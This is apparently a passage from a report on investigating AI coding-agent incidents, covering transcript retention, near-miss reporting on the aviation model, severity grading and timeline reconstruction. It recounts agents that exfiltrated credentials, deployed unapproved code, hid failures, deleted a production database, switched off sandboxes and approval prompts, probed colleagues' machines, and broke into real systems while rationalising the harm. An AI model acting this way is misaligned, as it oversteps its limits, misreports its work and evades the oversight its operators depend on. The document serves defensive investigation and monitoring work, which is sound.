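*FALC* (2026), a model for forensic work on AI systems, notes that traces of use may be on the user's device, a server or both. It also lists billing records, which can show that a session took place even if its contents are gone.

The copy on a developer's laptop is easily lost. Anthropic says that Claude Code stores transcripts there as plain text for 30 days by default. Users can change that period, and tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* that they can also set non-interactive runs, which are often unattended, to save nothing. OpenClaw, another agent, deletes log files after 24 hours. Its session transcripts are separate from those logs, and *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that they were the richest evidence in the system.

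The vendor may also have a copy of the records. The table gives the default retention periods for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, according to documentation from May to September 2026. The six-year figure comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the audit-log figures come from Farrag and Saber. The figures for Copilot conversations come from Hyrax's *Two GitHub Copilot Defaults Your Legal Team Hasn't Seen*, a blog post by another vendor that a company should check against GitHub's own terms.

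| Record | Default period |
|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript on the user's machine | 30 days |
| Claude Code data held by Anthropic, business plans | 30 days |
| Claude Code data held by Anthropic, individual plans | 5 years if the user allows its use to improve models, otherwise 30 days |
| Local Claude Code transcripts in Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for organisations | 6 years, unless the organisation sets its own period |
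| Copilot cloud agent data | Indefinite |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub's website | 28 days, changing to the life of the account on 28 September 2026 |
| GitHub audit log | 180 days, but 7 days for Git events |

Some businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which the vendor doesn't normally store their prompts and outputs. The Compliance API doesn't capture their local sessions either, so the laptop may have the only transcript. But according to IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 since 9 June 2026, even for these customers. Zero retention also doesn't cover Claude Managed Agents, whose transcripts Anthropic keeps until the customer deletes them.

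Some events take much longer than 30 days to discover. The false homicide tip came to light after 72 days, and the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 came to light after at least six months. Under a 30-day limit, the transcripts of both would have been deleted before anyone looked for them.

Ezell and colleagues note that the people who report an incident may have no access to the model's reasoning traces, even when the developer does. On the first day, the company should send the vendor the session identifier and the time of the event, and ask it to preserve whatever records it has. *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026) similarly recommends collecting evidence early, because it may be spread across several services whose retention periods the customer doesn't control.

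A company's safest option is to send records to its own storage as the agent works. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes one way to do this. Enterprise customers with centrally managed accounts can receive prompts, responses and tool calls from the web, command-line and editor versions of Copilot, but an administrator must first turn the feature on.

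### Isolated machines

Companies often run an agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, to limit the damage the agent can do. Anthropic found that this also limits what security staff can see. Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and customers asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors activity on each computer, could not inspect it. From the outside, the virtual machine looked like a single opaque process.

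Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. So although an isolated agent may do less harm, it may take longer to catch. The exported logs are also less independent than the endpoint software's own record would have been, because they come from the product under investigation.

Anthropic has since moved the part of Cowork that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, mainly so that the agent could still respond when the machine failed to start. The agent still runs code inside the virtual machine, where endpoint software can't monitor it.

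Records are also harder to preserve on temporary machines. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, for example, its files last only for the session. A company that runs coding agents on similar machines should export their logs continuously, because the machine will be gone by the time anyone asks for them. Isolation is still worth keeping because it limits damage even when nobody is watching.

### Standards for recording agent activity

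In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) observe that no widely adopted standard lets a company trace a code change back to the agent session that produced it. They work for JFrog, a vendor of software delivery tools, and propose their own format. It requires each session log to have an identifier, the name and version of the software running the agent, and a list of timestamped events. After the agent's work becomes a commit, a separate program signs a statement containing a digital fingerprint of each log, so anyone can detect a later edit.

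The agent must have no access to the log store or the signing key. Even then, Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, a valid signature doesn't prove that a log is complete or true, and signing doesn't prevent deletion. They report no results from using their design. The format makes the model's name optional, although an investigator needs the exact version. Logs that include the name have separate fields for the model requested and the model used, which is worth copying.

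Other efforts are drafts or cover only part of the problem. In its standard for AI systems, the security organisation OWASP asks for logs of critical actions to include who approved them, when, with what parameters and with what result. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but those duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and don't automatically apply to a coding tool. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes and to have a way to stop the agents, but its guidance is general. For now, companies have to decide for themselves what to record, and the checklist from Ezell and colleagues is a good basis.

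### Privacy, secrets and cost

Full logging produces a lot of material. The 45 real coding-agent sessions examined in *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) averaged about 2,270 raw records and 460 tool executions each. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) suggests keeping recent logs in full and storing simplified or compressed versions of older ones. It also reports that AI-written summaries of the logs sometimes left out or obscured the agent's decisions, so compressing the original files is much safer than replacing them with summaries.

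Secrets in the records are a more serious concern than storage. Tool results can contain passwords or customer data, which anyone who can open a plain-text transcript can read. OpenClaw stores its service credentials in a folder near its transcripts, so an investigator who copies everything also copies working keys. This is another reason to revoke credentials before copying the records.

Transcripts also show how individual developers work. If managers use them to judge performance, developers will have a good reason to switch recording off.

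Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an event needs investigation, and keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work. Incident reports would include a redacted version of the logs, and investigators could request the full record. A company might keep logs of sessions with production access for a year, long enough to cover even the six-month case above, and delete other logs after a few months. It should restrict who can open the full records and log each access, as Anthropic says it does when its staff review retained data.

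Ezell and colleagues warn that a full investigation may be impossible under zero retention, where the vendor does not store a company's prompts. This warning applies to the vendor's copy, but the company can still keep a complete record itself.

### Records that other agents can read

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running an internal security exercise tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat attempts. Staff then shared the prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, so this record of the attack could have triggered it again.

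An agent could also pick up a malicious prompt from an incident ticket, or from a transcript that someone gives it to analyze. Responders should describe the prompt in the ticket and keep its text in a restricted file that agents can't search. If an agent has to read the original records, it should have no credentials, no internet access and no way to change anything. Anthropic's staff added a distinctive string to the Slack thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. This is worth doing too, although it reveals the problem only after an agent has read the text.

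## Reporting and grading near misses inside the organisation

Near misses are easy to keep quiet because nobody has any damage to explain. In the renewal-price case, the two engineers could have agreed that the code was fine and gone back to work. The agent would still have been able to release unreviewed code, and nobody who could change that would have known.

### Who can file a report

The engineer who ran the session usually knows the most about an event but also has the most to lose by reporting it. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, warns that audit logs name the engineer instead of the agent. She may also have approved the agent's action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and after enough of them people stop paying close attention. Reporting the event can mean admitting that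 she clicked "approve" without reading the prompt.

An agent's attempt to delete a shared database is worth reporting even if the developer refused it, because the next person who sees the same approval prompt may accept it. The developer who refused will probably feel that the matter is closed.

Someone who notices a near miss in a log may not report it, either to avoid seeming to accuse a friend or because they assume the friend will report it. It helps if the form covers only the event, with no line for who was at fault, and if duplicate reports cause no trouble.

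Monitors tend to report too much, but an alert can also reach only the wrong person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A company that copies this should have the software file a report at the same time, or only the user will hear of a real event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of the company's frontier agents, which produces reports without anyone having to volunteer them.

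An agent can file a report with little effort, but only about actions it classes as mistakes. The renewal-price agent may well have treated the release as the natural last step of its task. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, describes requiring a coding agent to log its own errors, each with an automated safeguard against a repeat. After one error, the agent logged a promise to check its queries more carefully. An agent's report is a good reason to look at a session, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

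### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

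The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme had received no reports after six months. It adds that the airline pilots' union argued that the FAA could not be the one to receive reports, and that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would put people off. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 on the principle that reporting should be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

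NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the limits of this protection. A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or a licence suspension by reporting the event within 10 days of when it happened, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The violation has to be inadvertent. It can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rule.

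Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, choose some for detailed analysis, and may telephone the reporter. As proof of filing, NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name. It destroys the original report after the analysis.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA's analysts can alert an organisation with the power to fix it, which NASA lacks. After one alert in 2023, an FAA office found that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and sent about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

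### What a software team can copy

Reports should go to someone who has no say in the engineers' pay or promotion. A software company can't send its reports to NASA, as aviation does, but aviation also has a scheme for single employers. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which an airline or other operator works with the regulator and usually a union. The scheme has 767 programmes at 262 operators. A software company could set up a similar small group to receive reports, with at least one member whom the engineers choose.

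The promise of protection should be as specific as the FAA's. For example, a company could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an unintended mistake that they report within ten days of learning of it. The promise need not cover the agent, and the company can restrict the agent's access at once. But the company should be careful about doing so, because a team that loses its agent after every report will stop reporting.

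Confidentiality is harder to copy. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that C3RS, an American railway scheme modelled on ASRS, had trouble protecting reporters' identities at smaller railways. In a team of eight engineers, the name of the code repository may be enough to identify the reporter. A company also can't destroy the original records as NASA does, because reviewers need the trajectory. It is more honest to promise that only the review group will see the reporter's name.

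Multer and colleagues found that railway reports often lacked detail. Software teams have one advantage here, because the agent's saved trajectory already contains most of what the reporter would have to write down.

A trial of C3RS at three terminals of a large freight railway shows what else can go wrong. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) reports that employees doubted that reports would stay confidential and that they would be protected from discipline. The trial was due to last 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. The training ran for two days, so anyone who was absent or joined later missed it.

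Each terminal had its own review team. One team found that outdated terminology was a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed a wider correction. In software too, a local fix is quite likely to leave the same problem elsewhere, because teams often copy each other's agent settings and permissions.

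### A one-page report

The form leaves out causes because a reporter should be able to finish it in about ten minutes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar choice by the European Commission, whose serious-incident template requires little causal information at first and leaves root causes to the final report. The form might look like this for the renewal-price deployment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
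| Task given | Prepare a change to the renewal-price code for a colleague to check |
| Action taken | The agent edited and tested the code, installed it in staging and then deployed it to production |
| Authority for it | None. The engineer asked for a draft, although her credentials allowed a deployment |
| Actual effect | None found so far. Someone still has to check the renewals since the release |
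| Worst credible effect | A pricing error overcharges customers for several weeks before anyone notices |
| What stopped the harm | Nothing. The code happened to be correct |
| How it came to light | By chance. A colleague saw the release in the deployment log while looking into a slow job |
| Times | Release: known, from the log. Discovery: the next day, exact time estimated |
| Records | Session identifier and location of the saved copy |
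| Reporter | Visible only to the review group |

The "What stopped the harm" field should list only things that would work again, such as a permission check or a required approval. "The tests passed" doesn't belong there, because the tests would not have stopped the agent from releasing code with an error they didn't cover. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer and probably the most useful one on the form.

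### Grading the event

A single severity score can't describe an event that did no damage but easily could have. The company can instead grade such an event twice on the same scale, once for the harm that occurred and once for the worst credible harm.

| Level | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Minor: extra work for one team, easy to undo |
| 2 | Serious: disrupts customers or other teams, but the company can put it right |
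| 3 | Severe: permanent loss of important data, a long outage or a leak of customer data |

The renewal-price deployment is 0/2, since the company could have refunded any overcharge. The company records detection separately as "control" if an alert or routine check found the event, "search" if someone was looking for events of that kind, and "chance" otherwise. This event was found by chance, so its full entry is "0/2, chance". If detection were part of the score, a severe event that an alert caught at once might get the same number as a minor one that nobody could have noticed, even though the two need different fixes.

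Aviation has a precedent called Event Risk Classification. As described in guidance from ICAO (2024), the United Nations' aviation agency, the method grades an event by the most credible accident it could have led to and by how effective the remaining barriers against that accident were. According to slides from ICAO, judging the barriers is partly subjective, but a good understanding of the usual ones can make it less so. On the form above, the barriers belong under "what stopped the harm".

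The method grades each event by its "most credible" outcome. Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons, argues that grading by the worst credible outcome would put every event in the top row. This could easily happen with coding agents, because an agent with a command line could in theory have deleted almost anything. The grader should therefore start from what the agent actually did and add no more than one ordinary failure, such as a bug in the code. Under this rule, the grader would consider an error in the renewal prices but not the loss of the customer database, which would have required the agent to do something else entirely.

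Having two grades also makes it less important whether an event is called an incident or a near miss. At Rousseau's company, Rootly, an agent was moving feature flags, the settings that switch parts of a product on and off, from one system to another. It changed the wrong flag in the wrong system and broke a feature in staging for hours before anyone noticed. Rousseau calls this a near miss, although it did disrupt staging. A grade of 1/2 records both that minor disruption and what the same mistake could have done in production.

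### OpenAI's three low-severity examples

In July 2026 OpenAI described three actions by an internal model that it had judged low-severity. The company had paused access to the model after the model got round several restrictions, and had then built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low-severity.

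The grades below are estimates, because OpenAI doesn't describe what the machines contained. A pod is an isolated unit in which a computing cluster runs software.

| What the model did | Actual harm | Worst credible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Started a second coding session with the approval prompts and sandbox switched off, to use a project-tracking tool that didn't require this | 0 | 2, if a mistake in that session had reached shared systems |
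| Looked for a missing resource by logging in to its owner's other pods, and tried but failed to log in to colleagues' pods | 0, or 1 if the owner would have objected | 2, if one colleague's pod had been open and the model had disrupted work there |
| Ran a command to end every process it had permission to end on a pod, which timed out | 0 | 1 or 2, depending on what else was running |

The detection grade is "search" for all three, because the monitor missed them and people found them by studying the replays. In everyday use they could have gone unnoticed.

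The third example is the hardest to grade. Many of the model's file searches had got stuck, and every command it ran was hanging. It then ran `kill -9 -1`, which ends processes immediately, without letting programs save their work. The command never took effect.

The low severity rating is defensible. Even if the command had worked, it could have affected only one pod. Engineers sometimes clear a hung machine in much the same way, and the model seems to have been trying to do that. OpenAI was also comparing it with far worse behaviour, such as escaping a sandbox to publish code on GitHub, and a severity label that covered both would be of little use.

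However, the time-out was not a safeguard. The fault that led the model to run the command probably also stopped the command, which would have worked on a machine with a slightly milder fault. ICAO's method gives a worse grade to an event that only luck made harmless, because no effective barrier remained. The label also affects how well the monitor seems to have performed. OpenAI restored limited access after this test, and if the time-out helped to make the third example "low", the test was less reassuring than it seems.

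"Low" is probably right if the pod held only the model's own stuck job, but it is wrong if the owner had days of unsaved work running there. OpenAI doesn't say which. Either way, the time-out should lower only the grade for actual harm.

### Two internal logs

Meiklejohn is one of the few people to have published counts from a log of coding-agent errors. He was building Zabriskie, a social app for live concerts, with several AI agents. About two weeks in, he began requiring a log entry for every mistake, whether a bug, a wrong assumption or a broken rule. By 3 April 2026 the log had 64 incidents.

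| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Speed over verification: released or declared finished without testing | 31 |
| Knew the rule and broke it anyway | 19 |
| Hid or swallowed a failure | 13 |
| Didn't consider how users would experience the change | 11 |
| Didn't check an assumption | 9 |

The categories overlap, so these counts add up to 83. On 2 April, for example, a concert had started but the app still listed it as upcoming. When Meiklejohn told the agent that the show was live, it changed the production database directly, despite a standing rule to make such changes only through migrations (scripts that apply recorded changes). The direct change also removed his best chance to test the repaired code, because it left nothing for the code to correct.

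The figures give a reviewer some idea of what to look for, but they don't show how common each problem is elsewhere. They come from one person's project, and Meiklejohn doesn't give the number of sessions to compare them with. He believed that urgency makes agents careless, which may have influenced how he and the agent classified events. The evidence for "knew the rule" is partly the agent's own explanation afterwards, which may be wrong. Many entries are ordinary bugs that wouldn't count as near misses at a larger company.

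The log also includes only the failures that someone noticed. While working on the concert problem, Meiklejohn found that an earlier job to add map coordinates to every venue had silently failed, leaving 204 of 684 scheduled shows without them. The count of hidden failures would have been lower if he had not been investigating something else.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents, but has published only examples from it. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations on a production database. The company attributes these to overeagerness, meaning the model was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended. In an example adapted from the log, which is close to the renewal-price case,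 a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic also used such records to test auto mode. It collected 52 real overeager actions that employees had either refused at the time or flagged later, and auto mode let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Each extra report would improve the estimate a little, but Anthropic explains that the set is small because someone has to capture and label each event.

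### Which reports to review

A company can't investigate every report in depth, and NASA doesn't try to. Its analysts put every report in a broad category but choose only some for detailed study. A software company could sort its reports like this:

| Report | Response |
|---|---|
| Actual harm of 2 or 3, or worst credible harm of 3 | Review on its own |
| Worst credible harm of 2, and either chance revealed it or nothing would stop a repeat | Review on its own |
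| Worst credible harm of 2, and a working control caught it | Review in a monthly batch |
| Worst credible harm of 1 | Review in a monthly batch |
| Worst credible harm of 0 | Count it and close it |

The renewal-price deployment gets its own review under the second rule. OpenAI's third example would also get one if the pod held other people's work, because nobody can rely on a time-out happening again.

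Reviewing near misses in batches helps to reveal patterns. In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens. One such report might seem minor, but if five teams each sent one in the same month, the company would have good reason to think that working tokens had been left in too many places. Those reports should then be reviewed together as a group. This works only if one person reads every team's reports, which is where the railway trial fell short.

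Screeners will sometimes close a report they should have kept. Each month, someone else should read a few of the closed reports and grade them again without seeing the first grade.

### What a rising count means

More reports may mean that agents are misbehaving more, or that people are reporting more of what they see. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Similarly, the FAA's six months without a report in 1975 didn't mean that nothing had gone wrong.

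A rise in reports can also look like better news than it is. Walsh's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed a 52% increase in 2023 over 2020 as a sign that people were engaged in safety. But the increase was mostly a recovery from the pandemic, when airlines flew much less. NASA's yearly figures show 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023.

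A software company should therefore divide its count by the number of agent sessions, or by the number of sessions with production access if it is counting deployments. It also needs a measure that doesn't depend on staff reports, such as the daily comparison of deployments with approvals. Suppose staff report 3 unapproved deployments in one quarter and 9 in the next. If the comparison finds 12 in each quarter, reports tripled because staff reported a larger share of them. If it finds 12 in the first quarter and 36 in the second, staff reported 25% both times, and the number of unapproved deployments tripled.

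Managers shouldn't set a target for the number of near-miss reports, because staff can meet a low target by leaving near misses unreported and a high one by reporting trivia.

### Whether near-miss reporting prevents accidents

The evidence for these schemes is weaker than their popularity suggests. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several lasting changes, including a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Everyone in American aviation can use ASRS, so there is no similar group without it to compare against.

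Railways offer a more direct measurement. According to Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads*, a government study of one of the first four railways to try C3RS found that derailments fell by about 15% and that all nine of its measures of safety culture improved. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one railway, where other changes could explain some of the fall.

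Reports also can't prevent much unless they lead to good fixes. When Multer and colleagues classified the changes that railways made in response to C3RS reports, 43.5% were administrative or organisational and only 15.5% were engineering changes. A scheme could collect thousands of honest reports and still have little effect if most of them led only to a reminder to staff.

The case for near-miss reporting in software therefore rests mainly on how little effort it takes and on events like the one before TWA 514, when a warning existed but didn't reach the people who needed it. A software company can also test the benefit more easily than a railway can. If it starts the daily comparison a few months before it introduces the report form, it can see whether unapproved deployments per session fall afterwards. Introducing the form in half the teams first would make the test stronger, because the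 other half would serve as a control group.

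## Reconstructing what the agent did and why

A reviewer has to establish what the agent did before trying to explain why. The agent's trajectory is the obvious starting point, but it comes from the software under investigation. Reviewers are much less likely to get the timeline wrong if they also use records kept by the systems the agent touched, such as a deployment log or a cloud provider's audit log.

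### Building a timeline from two records

The reviewer should first make two separate lists of events, one from the trajectory and one from the systems' logs. If the reviewer uses one list to fill gaps in the other too early, the two will seem to agree.

The trajectory and the deployment log may use clocks that are set differently. In the renewal-price case, for example, the trajectory might show the agent installing the new version in staging at 15:31:02 and deploying it to production at 15:42:10, while the deployment log shows the same events at 15:33:47 and 15:44:55. Both events are 2 minutes and 45 seconds later in the log, so the difference probably comes from the clocks. If only the production deployment were later, the reviewer would have to ask what delayed it.

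After correcting the times, the reviewer can match entries by something more specific, such as a request number or the exact version released, though some entries will have no match. Times alone may not identify the right entry, because two sessions can run the same command within seconds of each other.

| Where the entry appears | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | The action took place | Whether the agent received the same result that the system logged |
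| Trajectory only | The command failed, something blocked it, or the system doesn't log that kind of action | The present state of the system, and any error message |
| System log only | A person, a script or another session used the same credentials, or the trajectory is incomplete | Other sessions from that day, including any that this agent started |

When the records disagree about what changed, the system's log is usually the better evidence, because an agent can misread a result and a tool can wrongly report success. But the trajectory may be the only evidence of what the agent saw before it acted. If the staging tool had printed "ready for production", for example, that message might appear nowhere else. If a conflict remains, the reviewer should include both entries in the timeline and explain which one they trust.

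A log entry is a second source only if the agent didn't write it. Commit messages and tickets often fail this test.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to Crane, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the cloud provider Railway. It used an API token it had found in an unrelated file to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

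Railway published its own version four days after the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed parts of Crane's account and contradicted others.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging | The agent was fixing something unrelated, and nobody had told it to delete a database |
| Token | Created to manage web domains | Stored on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account |
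| Request | One call | The same call, with the same volume identifier |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps off-site copies as well |
| Data | Three months missing as of 25 April | All recovered |

Railway's own systems processed the request and the token, so it is well placed to know about them. Its description of the task is weaker evidence, because a log of requests can't show what the agent was trying to fix. Railway probably learned about the task from Crane, so their agreement on it should count as one source.

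Evidence from outside the case also supports the account of the deletion. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer describes deleting the wrong production volume with the same call on 13 April. In a parallel thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the call deletes a volume immediately and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so this was apparently an easy mistake for a person to make too.

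Crane is the only source for what happened before the request, including the credential problem and the search for a token. He is also the only source for the figure of nine seconds, as ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* makes clear. Neither his post nor Railway's includes the agent's trajectory. Leib (2026) asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reports no reply in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page is therefore right to say that the agent was "reportedly" running Claude Opus 4.6.

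The trajectory would probably also settle a disagreement in the press. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane describes a staging task. Both could be loosely true, since the token reached production, but the tool calls would show which environment the agent was working in.

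### Where the accounts conflict

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token therefore had full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Crane seems to have been wrong about environments. He may have been right about operations, because Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that could manage domains but not delete volumes. A reviewer could settle this by asking Railway which token limits it offered on the day PocketOS created the token.

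Crane reasonably but wrongly concluded that the backups were gone, because Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the dashboard showed none. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups' entries and made them look unavailable. He doesn't say outright which copy Railway used for the recovery. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, an unidentified poster says it was a snapshot Railway held at the infrastructure level.

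Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but it is unclear when the two were first properly in touch. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer about recovery more than 30 hours later. He also quotes a reply from Cooper and then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, but the message reproduced by Tom's Hardware is dated 27 April, perhaps because of a time-zone difference or because it was a second post. Either way, the data was missing for roughly two days.

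Crane confirmed that the data was recovered, Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it, and Tom's Hardware describes it as restored "apparently in full". None of them gives the before-and-after record counts a reviewer would need to confirm this. In the meantime, PocketOS had gone back to work on a three-month-old backup. Any bookings its customers made during those two days would have been in a different database from the recovered one, so somebody would have had to merge them.

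### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this answer as proof, "the agent on the record, in writing". Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the same answer. Five months later, Fadilpašić (2026) took the headline *'I broke something'* from an apology by a Claude Code agent that had deleted 48,000 files.

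A language model generates text a small piece at a time, based on the text already in its context. When the agent sent the deletion request, that text included its task, its rules and the credential error. By the time it answered Crane, the text also included the deletion and his question, sent just after he had lost his database. The model wrote a new account of the event from that text, rather than looking up a motive it had stored when it acted. Its explanation may still be correct, but the model could have written the same words if something else had caused the deletion.

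In its September assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic gave models transcripts of other models' actions, presented as their own, and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted to bias nearly every time, which shows that a model can admit to bias in actions it did not take.

A reviewer can still use the PocketOS answer as a list of things to check.

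| What the agent wrote | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Read the user's prompts |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | Look for the documentation among its tool calls |
| It hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume | Look for a command that would have shown this |
| It broke a rule against destructive commands | Read the rule |
| It had guessed that only staging would be affected | Repeat the session with that point made clear |

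As the agent quoted it, the rule forbids destructive *git* commands, meaning commands to the version-control tool that tracks changes to code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, but the agent stretched the rule to cover it by arguing that the deletion was far worse than the commands the rule named. Crane concluded from the agent's answer that Cursor's safeguards and his own project rules had both failed. Judging by the quoted wording, though, the rules may never have mentioned cloud storage, and a reviewer who accepted the confession would miss that.

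The claim about guessing is the most useful lead. If the agent really believed the volume was a staging one, the trajectory should contain the result it copied the volume's identifier from, and the reviewer can see how that result was labelled.

Answers about recovery need checking in the same way, as Replit's agent showed when it wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

### How Anthropic investigated its models' reasons

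In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures. It said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' reasoning traces, in which they regularly called the real internet simulated. In September the company withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had said.

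Anthropic examined the three cases by reading the traces, asking follow-up questions, resampling from edited transcripts, and analysing the models' internal activity. Its investigation is the most detailed published example of this kind of inquiry.

The researchers compared each trace with the evidence the model had received. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious package, clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Fresh copies of the same model, shown each tool result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. For the internal research model, the figures were 31% and 66% while it was deliberating whether the internet was real. These gaps are good evidence that the context affected how the models read the results. Some of the effect could be legitimate, because the original prompt told the models they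 had no internet access, and the fresh copies never saw that prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7's trace didn't fit the July explanation at all. The model wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but continued.

### Asking the model questions

Anthropic cut each transcript at a chosen point, inserted a follow-up question from a human, and sampled the answer many times. This method shows how a model's stated view changes over a session. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers. Within 200 actions the share fell to about 15%, and it was then close to zero for a long stretch.

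Mythos 5's answers varied considerably with the wording of the question. It acknowledged harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it backed away from the admission 56% of the time and claimed to be certain that the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases.

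In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered every time that it did not. A reviewer who asked only the initial question would have recorded an honest misunderstanding, though starting with the follow-up questions might have led them to record a confession.

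These answers are evidence of how the model responds to questions. They aren't a reliable guide to its motive, although if two of them contradict each other, at least one isn't an honest report.

### Resampling with edited evidence

Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in the recorded trajectory. If the researcher changes one detail and the model's actions change, that detail probably mattered, regardless of the model's own explanation. The table gives the share of reruns in which each outcome occurred.

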